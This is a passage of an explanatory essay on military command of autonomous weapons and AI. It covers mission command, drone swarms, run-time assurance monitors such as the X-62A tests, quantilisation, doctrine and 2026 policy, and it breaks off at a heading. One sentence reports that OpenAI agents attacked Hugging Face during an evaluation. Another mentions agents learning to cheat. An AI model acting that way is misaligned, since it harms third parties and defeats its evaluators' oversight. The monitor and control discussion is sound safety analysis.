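A commander who cannot keep up with every new version of a machine's software could stop trying to predict its moves and instead tell it only what to achieve and what never to do. Armies have commanded junior officers in much this way since the nineteenth century, so they have plenty of experience of when it works.

### Why commanders accept surprises from people

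Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and trusts subordinates to choose the means. The practice comes from Prussia, where Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, believed that no plan held with certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, adds that no single person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle. It quotes General George Patton, who welcomed surprises from his own side and advised telling people what to do but not how, because "they will surprise you with their ingenuity".

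In the manual, the commander's intent sets both the goal and the limits of a subordinate's initiative. Subordinates should report what they mean to do if there is time. They should depart from their orders without asking only when they can't reach the commander or when asking first would lose a fleeting opportunity. Commanders also tighten and loosen control within one operation. An air assault needs precise timing while the helicopters fly in and land, but much less detailed control once the troops are on the ground.

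One of the manual's examples is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman in April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and left him free to choose how, but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman sent one six days later. Grant had left the moves to Sherman but could still foresee some of them, because before Sherman marched he could read a plan that the Confederates could not see.

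*The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017) argues against making delegation the default. It points out that George Custer was practising mission command when he led his men to disaster at the Little Bighorn. Subordinates vary in ability and read a situation differently, the paper argues, so their actions diverge as they get more freedom. This divergence is useful when an army needs to find a new approach, but harmful when its units have to act together.

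Commanders also state their intent less well than the theory requires. The Government of Canada's *Short Bursts* reports that the psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 intent statements from American units in training. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and only 19 per cent gave the purpose of the mission. General Townsend, then head of US Army training, said that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Operations still go ahead on such statements, presumably because soldiers work out most of what the commander left unsaid.

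### What a machine can and cannot supply

The American manual lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A machine can be competent. Falco flew better than its human opponent, at least in the conditions it had trained for. The other six principles are harder for a machine to meet.

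Soldiers develop a shared understanding through years of the same schools, exercises and vocabulary. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) think that a soldier could one day give an autonomous swarm an objective, with its purpose and limitations, if the soldier and the algorithm had a common set of reference points. They want the Army to build a "living inventory" of these from recorded decisions. The inventory would help in situations that resemble past ones, but it would contain little about what every officer takes for granted, because nobody writes that down. For example, an officer told to get a drone safely across the country would know not to shelter it beside a passenger train, even without an order forbidding it.

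People also use common sense to recognise their mistakes, as Jules Hurst points out in *Tools Are Not Strategies*, an essay in a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point. A human driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, whereas a self-driving car might carry on because nothing in its training marks the collision as a mistake. Newer systems built on language models have far more general knowledge than the software Hurst describes, but they may not act on it when their score rewards something else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, for example, probably knew enough to recognise that the attack was out of bounds.

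Trust means something different when the subordinate is a machine. A commander who trusts a captain's character and motives doesn't need to know the captain's methods. The British defence institute RUSI defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations of its behaviour, without assuming that it has intentions or morality. Trust in this sense is nearly the same as predictability, so a commander who can't predict a machine well can't make up for that with trust, as they could with a person.

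Experience can still build confidence. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, cites a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground saw drones as riskier than crewed aircraft, though those who had worked with drones more often were more likely to prefer them. Michael, a US Air Force major, concludes that a weapon with little human supervision needs much more testing than one on a "short tether" to an operator. But when a weapon uses learned software, soldiers may go into battle with a newer version than the one they have experience with.

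Accountability is the requirement that a machine can't meet at all. Under the American manual, subordinates answer to their commander for how they use their authority, and the commander alone remains responsible for what they do. A captain who exceeds the intent risks a ruined career or a court-martial, which helps keep initiative disciplined. A machine can be penalized in its training score, but only for offences that engineers foresaw. Its commander is still responsible for what it does, but loses the threat of punishment as a means of control.

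### Four ways to control a swarm

A commander may be able to tolerate initiative from one drone but not the combined initiative of a hundred. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) describes four ways of coordinating many machines, from most to least centralised.

| Model | How the drones coordinate | Speed | Resistance to jamming | Foresight of each drone's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects all reports and gives each drone its task | Finds a good overall plan quickly, reacts slowly to local events | Poor, since it needs fast links to every drone | High |
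| Hierarchical | Squad controllers direct a few drones each and take orders from above | Fairly quick at both | Better, since a squad that loses contact can carry on | Fairly high |
| Consensus | Drones vote or bid for tasks | Needs several rounds of messages | Works on weak links, but not on none | Fairly low |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to what its neighbours do, as birds in a flock do | Reacts at once, may take long to find the best solution | No messages to jam | Low |

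Scharre describes a loss of predictability only for the fully decentralised swarm, whose specific actions "would not necessarily be predictable in advance". The other entries in the last column follow from how the models work. The commander can read a central planner's whole plan before the drones carry it out. When drones bid for tasks, the result depends on what each has just sensed.

Scharre uses human soldiers to illustrate the decentralised extreme. On D-Day in 1944, the airdrop over Normandy scattered Allied paratroopers far from their drop zones. This wrecked detailed Allied plans, but it also left small groups of soldiers around, behind and inside the German formations, and the Germans found them nearly impossible to counter. Scharre thinks that troops in that situation may need no more guidance than to head for the gunfire and "shoot anyone not dressed like you".

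The American manual describes a very similar case in Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots blew 3,400 paratroopers off course, and they attacked whatever German or Italian targets were near. Because reports of attacks came from everywhere, some German estimates put their numbers at ten times the real figure. In both cases, the scattering made the paratroopers harder for both their own generals and the enemy to predict. Both accounts come from writers who favour decentralised command, and neither shows how often scattered troops die. The manual mentions heavy losses in Sicily before anyone had landed.

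Scharre's rule works for paratroopers because they understand the exceptions it leaves out. A Norman farmer was not dressed like an American soldier, but no sane paratrooper needed an order to spare him. A machine that applied the rule as written would shoot him.

A second problem with simple rules is that an enemy who worked them out could steer the swarm, even if nobody could foresee its movements in detail. If every drone turns towards the nearest explosion, a few well-placed charges will draw the drones away from a headquarters. Hill and Niemi note that large groups, such as bees or starlings, coordinate spontaneously only when the rules are simple and the options few, and they doubt that war often meets those conditions.

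Fixed limits work well in a swarm if they apply to each drone separately. If no drone can cross a river, the swarm can't cross it, however the drones coordinate. But a limit on their combined effect can't be enforced one drone at a time. If each of fifty drones may attack one vehicle near a bridge, all fifty could pick the same vehicle, and fifty warheads would explode near the bridge even though every drone had kept to its limit. Preventing that requires some communication or dividing the targets before launch.

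Scharre expects armed forces to mix the models, for instance by letting drones coordinate among themselves while a human approves each use of force. Hill and Niemi predict that automation will move human control to higher levels of command, because a junior officer who tried to correct a fast, tightly coordinated swarm would have to process information faster than the swarm does. The useful human decisions would then be those made before the fight.

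### Turning intent into instructions

Human approval depends on a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), by the US Army intelligence officer Corbett, proposes a way to operate without the link. It uses the part of commander's intent that is easiest to encode, the "key tasks", which are the significant things a force must do to reach the desired end state.

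The proposal uses an imaginary reconnaissance drone as its example. Before launch, soldiers load a list of enemy systems in order of importance and a list of areas where these might be. The operator flies the drone until jamming cuts the link, and the software then falls back on the key tasks. The drone flies to each area in turn, navigating by motion sensors and landmarks if it has no satellite signal, and compares what its camera sees with the list of enemy systems. If it finds a match, it calculates the target's grid coordinates. It then flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until it can transmit the coordinates. The operator then gives it the same intent again or a new one.

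Corbett writes that the component technologies exist, but that no single military drone combined them in 2025 and little research had tried to encode written intent for military use. *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, from the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, summarises a broader proposal by David Petraeus, the retired American general, and a co-author named Flanagan. They want commanders to specify a system's permitted and prohibited actions, geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions, and what it should do if communications fail.

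Software can already do some of the translation. According to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), language models can turn an instruction such as "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints. One system, TypeFly, lets the model write programs only in a small language with commands such as take off, move, rotate and sense. Its designers wanted speed, and the restriction cut the delay to under half a second. It also limits programs to commands that people have listed, although a sequence of safe commands can still produce a dangerous flight. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) warns that a language model in command of an aircraft can hallucinate, or make things up.

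*OrbitTAMP* (2026) describes spacecraft software that handles gaps in an order more carefully. It uses a language model to turn an operator's sentence into a form with fields for priorities, hard constraints and the sequence of manoeuvres. The model is instructed to extract only what the operator stated and leave everything else blank. A military version would show a commander before launch which questions the order had left open. It could show only questions that have a field on the form, so it would miss one about passenger trains, which nobody would have thought to include.

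Critics of the general idea doubt that any such translation amounts to intent. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre warns that an AI system unable to interpret its superior's intent would cause a total breakdown of mission command. It adds that the system must also be able to explain its own intent to the people and machines around it. Corbett's drone does neither, because it has a list of things to look for but no representation of why anyone wants them found. Suppose the purpose was to open a road that the enemy has just abandoned. A sergeant would notice and go to see where the enemy went, while the drone would keep visiting the areas on its list.

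Corbett seems to accept this, since the proposal recommends specific, closed tasks to keep humans part of the decision to kill. This is closer to detailed orders with a contingency plan than to mission command. It makes a drone more predictable to its commander than a human scout would be, but the enemy can exploit that predictability too. If drones always visit areas in the listed order and fly home along the line to their operator, an enemy could jam one and follow it back. The drones could use a key shared with the commander to vary the order and the route home, so that the commander could still predict both.

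In Hurst's essay, recognition software may run unsupervised if the harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, if the harm is reversible, or if an operator can reduce the risk with control measures. Software that could give a wrong grid coordinate qualifies if a human checks the coordinate before the artillery fires. A mistake with a warhead meets neither of the first two conditions, so the software may run unsupervised only if control measures can reduce the risk.

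### A monitor that can overrule the controller

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the case to introduce run-time assurance, in which a simple, tested monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to break a limit. The controller can be a human, as it was here, or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

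The method has five steps.

1. Engineers write the limit as a quantity that must not fall below zero, such as the distance to a boundary.
2. They design a backup manoeuvre that is easy to analyse, such as braking or a level turn.
3. During flight, the monitor works out what would happen if the backup began now.
4. If the backup would still keep the aircraft within the limit with some margin, the controller's command goes through unchanged.
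5. If the margin has nearly gone, the monitor replaces or modifies the command until the danger has passed.

The third step is the important one, because an aircraft can be inside its limit and already bound to break it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. For a drone that flies straight at a boundary with speed v and can brake at a rate a, the safe states are those where the distance d satisfies

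d ≥ v² / 2a

With braking of 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second and 160 metres from 40. A monitor that waited until the drone reached the line would act too late to keep it from crossing.

This calculation does not depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so earlier tests of the monitor, like those of a separate fuse circuit, stay valid after the controller is retrained. Hobbs and colleagues add that the monitor should increase confidence in a controller that people already have some reason to trust, not replace that confidence.

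The best flight evidence comes from the X-62A, the modified F-16 that has also flown AI dogfights. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor that blends commands gradually:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the safety margin that would remain if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and β sets how sharply the monitor intervenes. With β = 1, the backup makes up 5 per cent of the command at h = 3, 37 per cent at h = 1 and all of it at h = 0.

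Over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the controls respond with a slight delay. That overshoot hardly matters for a pilot's comfort, but a boundary around a village needs a margin to allow for such delays.

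A pilot who tries to break the limits is a good stand-in for an unreliable program, though a learned policy could still produce combinations of speed and attitude that no pilot would try. The monitor's model of the aircraft also ignores wind and assumes that the plane is upright. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a test arrangement for a neural network in which a second monitor and a human safety pilot back up the first monitor, but a drone on a one-way mission would have no safety pilot.

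A monitor can enforce only limits on things it can measure. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation by the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, raises the question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler than the learned part. They usually can for limits on position, height, speed and time. But a monitor enforcing "never attack a civilian" would have to recognise civilians, and would need a learned recogniser with the same weaknesses as the one it checks. The practical substitute is to confine the weapon to an area where civilians are unlikely to be.

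### Limits that an enemy can use

A geographic boundary is the easiest limit to enforce and one of the easiest for an enemy to discover. Suppose drones may not cross a river, and they attack parked trucks on the near bank on 30 per cent of nights. If they attacked the far bank at the same rate, the chance of trucks there going untouched for ten nights would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. An enemy that sees ten such nights can infer the limit and move its trucks to the far bank, where the drones will not attack them.

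The monitor can reveal the boundary sooner if drones always brake or turn back at the same distance from the river, whatever they were chasing. The enemy can also predict what the drones will do near the boundary, because the backup manoeuvre is simple by design. On the X-62A, it is a level turn in whichever direction is shorter. An enemy could lure drones towards the river and place a gun where they turn.

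Other limits would be of almost no use to an enemy who learned of them. A fuse that cannot arm within a kilometre of the launch site protects the launch crew, and an enemy who knew this would benefit only if its own troops were already that close. Much the same is true of a ban on entering a helicopter corridor behind friendly lines. An enemy would also gain little from knowing that a drone has a 40-minute time limit if its battery lasts only 45 minutes.

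Game theory gives a measure of the difference. If v*(L) is the best average that a policy can guarantee when it obeys the limit L and the enemy knows L, and v* is the best without the limit, then

price of L = v* − v*(L)

Banning the northern route removed the convoy's risk of losing ten ships at once, but raised its average losses by 8/7 of a ship per voyage. The fuse limit gives up almost nothing. The river boundary may give up a lot if most of the enemy's trucks can move across, and little if the only bridge is down. So a commander should ask what the enemy would do differently if it knew about a limit, as well as whether the enemy can observe it.

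A commander can make fixed limits harder to exploit by using a shared key to draw a smaller operating area for each flight, inside a fixed outer boundary. The enemy then sees drones turn back in different places, but each flight leaves part of the permitted area uncovered, and the enemy still has a sanctuary beyond the outer boundary. An unscrupulous enemy can also exploit limits that protect hospitals and schools by parking beside the buildings. But human pilots are subject to the same legal limits, so a force that replaces pilots with machines is at no added disadvantage if it keeps them. The US directive on autonomous weapons also calls for limits on time and area.

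### Searching less hard

Besides setting fixed limits that rule out particular actions, designers can restrict how hard a machine searches, which helps against harms that nobody thought to forbid. The simplest way is to stop at a plan that is good enough, which decision theorists call satisficing. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) presents research on agents that aim to meet set aspirations instead of maximising. A satisficing drone planner might accept the first route it finds with an 80 per cent chance of success. If it tries familiar routes first, it will usually fly one of them. But if a powerful search generates the candidates, the first acceptable route may well be the one beside the passenger train, because the threshold doesn't exclude it.

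Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, addresses this by tying the choice to familiar plans. It starts from a distribution P, the probability of each plan under ordinary practice, based for example on how often human pilots use it. The method ranks the plans by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to P. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, whereas a search for the apple with the best score might select the rotten one.

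*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact definition, from which a guarantee follows in one line. No plan x can have a probability Q(x) greater than P(x)/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative, including costs that no designer thought of,

Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x) c(x)

With q at 10 per cent, the expected harm is at most ten times what familiar practice causes.

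None of these works applies the idea to combat or discusses surprise. The toy dogfight with three tactics shows what each method would give up. As before, getting behind the opponent scores 0.5, climbing away scores 0.4 and shooting head-on scores 0.8. Suppose that one head-on attack in 50 ends in a collision, that the other tactics never cause one, and that nobody included collisions in the score.

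| Method | Get behind | Climb away | Shoot head-on | Average score | Fights that end in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human habit | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.49 | 1 in 5,000 |
| First familiar tactic that scores 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | None |
| Quantilisation, q = 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.53 | 1 in 500 |
| Quantilisation, q = 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 1 in 50 |
| Open-ended optimisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 1 in 50 |

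An enemy can always use its manual to predict what the satisficing program will do. Quantilisation at 10 per cent surprises an enemy who relies on the manual in one fight out of ten, and because it draws at random, even an enemy who knows the policy cannot tell which fight. But its odds come from human habit rather than from the game, so an enemy may be able to exploit them as it could exploit the fair coin in the convoy game. Only open-ended optimisation could find a fourth tactic that no pilot has ever flown. Quantilisation cannot, because it gives zero probability to any plan whose familiar probability is zero.

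The inequality that protects the commander also limits how much the AI can surprise the enemy. If no plan can be more than 1/q times as likely as in familiar practice, an enemy who prepares for each plan in proportion to how common it is in that practice will never underestimate one by more than that factor. Compared with knowing the true probabilities, such an enemy's forecast loses at most log₂(1/q) bits on average, or 3.3 bits at q = 10 per cent. Lowering q raises the limits on surprise and unforeseen harm by the same factor, so in this case there is a real trade-off between surprise and control.

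Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is sceptical of making agents optimise less strongly in general. It expects this to reduce performance significantly, because it weakens all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. It also discusses training agents to plan only over short horizons, which can stop them from learning elaborate ways to cheat. In a military planning agent, short horizons would probably also rule out long feints and the kind of sacrifices AlphaZero is famous for.

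*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how a quantilising agent could set its own threshold instead of relying on a designer's choice. Quantilisation's guarantee also covers only a single draw of a whole plan. A drone that made ten decisions in a row, drawing each from the best half of familiar actions, could multiply a familiar risk by as much as 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The guarantee limits harm only relative to what familiar plans would cause in the conditions of the next flight, and the enemy may have changed those conditions.

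*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. For a military machine, the source also affects how much it can surprise the enemy, because plans familiar to its owners may be unfamiliar to the enemy. A force that spent years testing odd tactics on closed ranges could build the distribution from those trials. Its planner would then draw only on tactics whose side effects its own people had seen, while an enemy working from the published manual would have prepared for different ones.

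## How official doctrine has handled the two demands

The main American rule for deciding when a machine is ready for battle is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version that Scharre helped to draft. It sets conditions for developing and using autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the update, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

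### What "function as anticipated" covers

The directive requires testing, training and tactics to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Its owners must therefore predict how the weapon will behave while an enemy tries to make it behave differently.

The directive does not require a weapon to surprise the enemy. Its closest requirement is for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. These could slow down an enemy who captures a drone and tries to study its software, although the directive presents them mainly as protection against interference. It also calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which means people on the weapon's own side. Neither requirement prevents an enemy from learning how a drone behaves by watching it fight.

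The directive requires predictability more strictly in results and limits than in individual moves. Its glossary defines the "unintended engagements" that testers have to reduce as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to civilians. By that standard, a head-on pass like Falco's would not be a failure if it hit only the intended aircraft. The directive also allows some risk. Under the glossary's definition, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which does not mean never attacking anything. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

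A weapon must also finish its attack within a time and area that match its commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. A drone in jammed airspace cannot ask for instructions, so it has to break off. The rule gives the commander a firm limit, but an enemy who learns the time limit could keep the drone busy with decoys until time runs out.

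### Evidence that would meet both demands

Owners can forecast how much worse a weapon will perform as an enemy adapts to it, even though the enemy will try things that the testers did not foresee. They can then check the forecast with a red team, a group from their own side that plays the enemy. For example, the owners of two drones could make the same forecast and fly each drone 100 times at every stage of the red team's learning to see whether the forecast holds.

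| What the red team has had | Forecast hits | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 90% | 88% | 90% |
| A week of watching the drone | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| A month with a copy of its software | 60% | 58% | 20% |

Drone A got steadily worse, but it functioned as anticipated. Drone B's owners were badly wrong about how it would perform against a well-prepared enemy, and an enemy in a long war is likely to be well prepared. In a summary, their error might look tolerable, because Drone B averaged 65 per cent against a forecast of 75.

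Flights alone give weaker evidence about limits, because even 300 flights without a breach are consistent with a breach rate of nearly one in 100. Most of the evidence that a limit will hold has to come from a run-time monitor or a separate fuse circuit.

A trial could also measure surprise by having both the owners and the red team forecast the drone's moves. If the drone uses a shared key to turn left or right with equal probability, the owners' squared error is 0, and the red team can't get below 0.25 on average. If the red team's error fell to 0.09, it would have found a habit as strong as turning left nine times out of ten, which a report that gave only hit rates would not show.

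The directive does not require forecasts of this kind, but it does require realistic tests that include possible enemy actions and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A red team with a copy of the software would be a good way to provide both. The weapon must withstand countermeasures that are "realistic and practicable". Hiding under a cardboard box was practicable for the Marines who beat DARPA's detector, but a test planner might not have thought it realistic.

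### When changed software needs a new review

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops use them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a base or crewed ship against incoming missiles. These guns have a narrow task, and an operator can stop them.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Whether a change requires review therefore depends largely on how broadly officials worded that approval. Approval for "recognition of armoured vehicles" might cover a dozen retrained networks, whereas approval for one particular network could require a new review after every retraining.

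Testers must also confirm that the software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", partly so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The directive requires further testing after each change to check that critical safety features still work. If there is an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's chapter on testing.

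The rules for retesting fit hand-written software better than learned software. They treat a weapon as moving between "operating states", which for a drone might be search, track, attack and return. Changes to the table of possible moves between those states may require the whole system to be tested again. Engineers could retrain the drone's recognition network without changing this table, yet the drone might then attack a tractor it would previously have ignored. The directive does require monitoring for design changes that call for more tests, so careful officials could still catch this, but they would have to compare the old and new networks' outputs on the same images.

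The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover planning software. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for closing this gap by defining autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. Such software can also produce plans that no officer had thought of, so their proposal would subject an important source of surprise to the same testing rules as drones.

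### A revision that is overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for military AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Bondar and Mande describe controllability as the ability to monitor a system's results and correct them. A drone without a communications link would need an onboard monitor to make corrections.

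Congress may write some of the current rules into law, which would prevent a defence secretary from changing them alone. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a version of the annual defence bill would do this for some of the directive's testing procedures. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The reports would need careful handling, because a full account of how a weapon fails would be useful to an enemy as well as to legislators.

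### A British definition that assumed predictable results

British doctrine went further than the American directive by including predictability in its definitions of automated and autonomous systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2, 2017) defined an automated system as one that follows rules people have set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It defined an autonomous system as one that understands a commander's higher-level intent and chooses its own course of action. Such a system's overall activity was expected to be predictable, though "individual actions may not be".

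This definition of an autonomous system describes what a commander would like from a human subordinate under mission command. But it assumes that the machine will pursue the right goal, which is what commanders most need someone to prove. A machine that pursued the wrong goal in surprising ways would not be a counterexample, because it would not count as autonomous. The definition of an automated system also has a gap. An enemy who captures the system's rules can use them too, and even its owners can't predict its output if they don't know what its sensors will encounter.

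Many learned systems fit neither category. Falco, for example, had learned to maximise a score in one kind of fight. It had no written rules that people could read to predict its moves, and it did not understand a commander's intent.

The definition also affected policy. Because it required a machine to understand intent, Britain could easily state in the same document that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that such systems might never exist. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to Parliament, that critics thought the definition set a very high and perhaps unattainable bar, and that it differed from the definitions many other countries used. The British doctrine classed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can detect and shoot down missiles without immediate supervision, as automated, but it would be autonomous under the American definition.

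The 2017 doctrine did make one kind of action predictable. It required all armed, remotely piloted aircraft to have an assured procedure for when they lost their communications link, such as circling, climbing, returning to base or flying to a safe area. Commanders therefore know what to expect when the link fails. But an enemy who knows the procedure can choose when the aircraft will carry it out, by jamming the link.

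The Ministry of Defence had withdrawn JDP 0-30.2 by April 2023, when Watts wrote, but newer publications cover its subject. The 2022 edition of the ministry's air power doctrine, JDP 0-30, repeated that Britain had no armed autonomous aircraft and did not intend to develop any. A policy paper from the same year, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed systems that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". The current rule is Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, which requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

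These texts put more weight on what people do with a machine than on whether it understands orders. People's actions are easier to check, but people can oversee a machine without being able to predict it. Watts reports that people supervising fast air-defence systems have sometimes seemed to lose track of the situation and of how the machines chose targets. An operator in that position may be able to stop the weapon but not know when to do so.

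### Predictability in the Geneva talks

China has objected in diplomatic papers to weapons that could surprise people by learning on their own. In its position paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva in April 2018, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover: lethality, the absence of human intervention throughout a task, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it starts, indiscriminate effects, and "evolution". In the English text, evolution means that a device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect. In a 2022 working paper, China used the same characteristics to describe unacceptable weapons, but accepted others, even highly autonomous ones, if humans could suspend them at any time.

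If this list covers only weapons that have every feature on it, it covers very little. A drone that kept learning in the field but had an off switch would not be covered. A weapon like Falco, which learned its surprising tactics in a simulator and stopped learning before it fought, probably wouldn't be either.

Chinese military writers have meanwhile taken an interest in AI that can devise unexpected strategies. Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese armed forces, wrote in 2017 that AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol had impressed Chinese military strategists, including some in the Joint Staff Department. They took it as a sign that AI might match or surpass human commanders at devising strategy. Some also expected combat to become so fast that humans would have to hand many decisions to machines. These were individual writers' views almost ten years ago, and they do not show what the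 Chinese armed forces now allow. They are also compatible with the diplomatic position, at least for planning, because a staff can read and reject an unexpected plan before anyone carries it out.

In September 2026, U.S. and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text under negotiation in Geneva, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Xinhua. These included requirements that AI weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review the targets AI identifies. The Post based its report on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. They made the changes on the last day, in a closed meeting where each of the two countries had about ten lawyers and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

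The report gives no reason for removing "predictable". A government might object to the word because it does not specify who should be able to predict the weapon's behaviour. The American directive already requires weapons to function as their owners anticipate, and a treaty could have required the same without making states reveal their weapons' moves to an enemy. Without the word, the text loses a shared promise that commanders will know what their weapons may attack. The text was not legally binding, and states planned to meet again in November to discuss whether to pursue a binding treaty.

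### Speed against imperfect alignment

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, shifted its emphasis to speed in January 2026. In its new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race that speed would win. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his conclusion that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behaviour matches what its owners want. The Department of War (2026) told each military department, combatant command and defence agency to choose at least three AI projects to speed up within 30 days. Its chief AI office would rank these projects by speed and impact and report on them every month.

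Speed matters militarily because slow testing can leave an army flying drones that the enemy has already learned to beat. Early use can also teach an army things about a machine that it would not learn on a test range. Bondar and Mande argue that Russia is gaining such knowledge by using autonomous systems in Ukraine, and that the United States will not match it by deliberating. They recommend gaining experience in American exercises, where mistakes are easier to contain.

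Whether moving fast is worth the risk depends on the weapon. Suppose that waiting 60 days for tests would cost an air force three aircraft, because its older software performs worse. The tests would reduce the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If C is the harm from such a failure, measured in lost aircraft, waiting is worthwhile when

0.04 × C > 3, or C > 75

The air force should not delay navigation software whose worst failure is a lost drone, but it should probably delay a swarm that might attack a friendly brigade. Hegseth treats the comparison as settled for military AI in general, although the result can differ between two programs on the same aircraft.

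The sentence also covers much ordinary software. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Much of that use is routine office work, where a bad answer may do little harm, but some is for planning and combat operations. The Decoder also reports that a Navy strategy has adopted the same judgement under the heading "Wartime Approach", which means assessing risks as if the country were already at war.

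The January strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, which still required tests before troops could use an autonomous weapon. But the directive uses words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" and "substantially", and officials decide what these mean in each case. An official whose superiors rank projects by speed has a reason to find the evidence sufficient sooner. The department could therefore accept less certainty about how a weapon will behave without amending the directive.

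The Pentagon has also moved to reduce the limits that vendors place on their products. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy of requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took action against the company. If vendors can no longer set such limits, commanders depend more on the Pentagon's own rules.

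### A command for autonomous warfare

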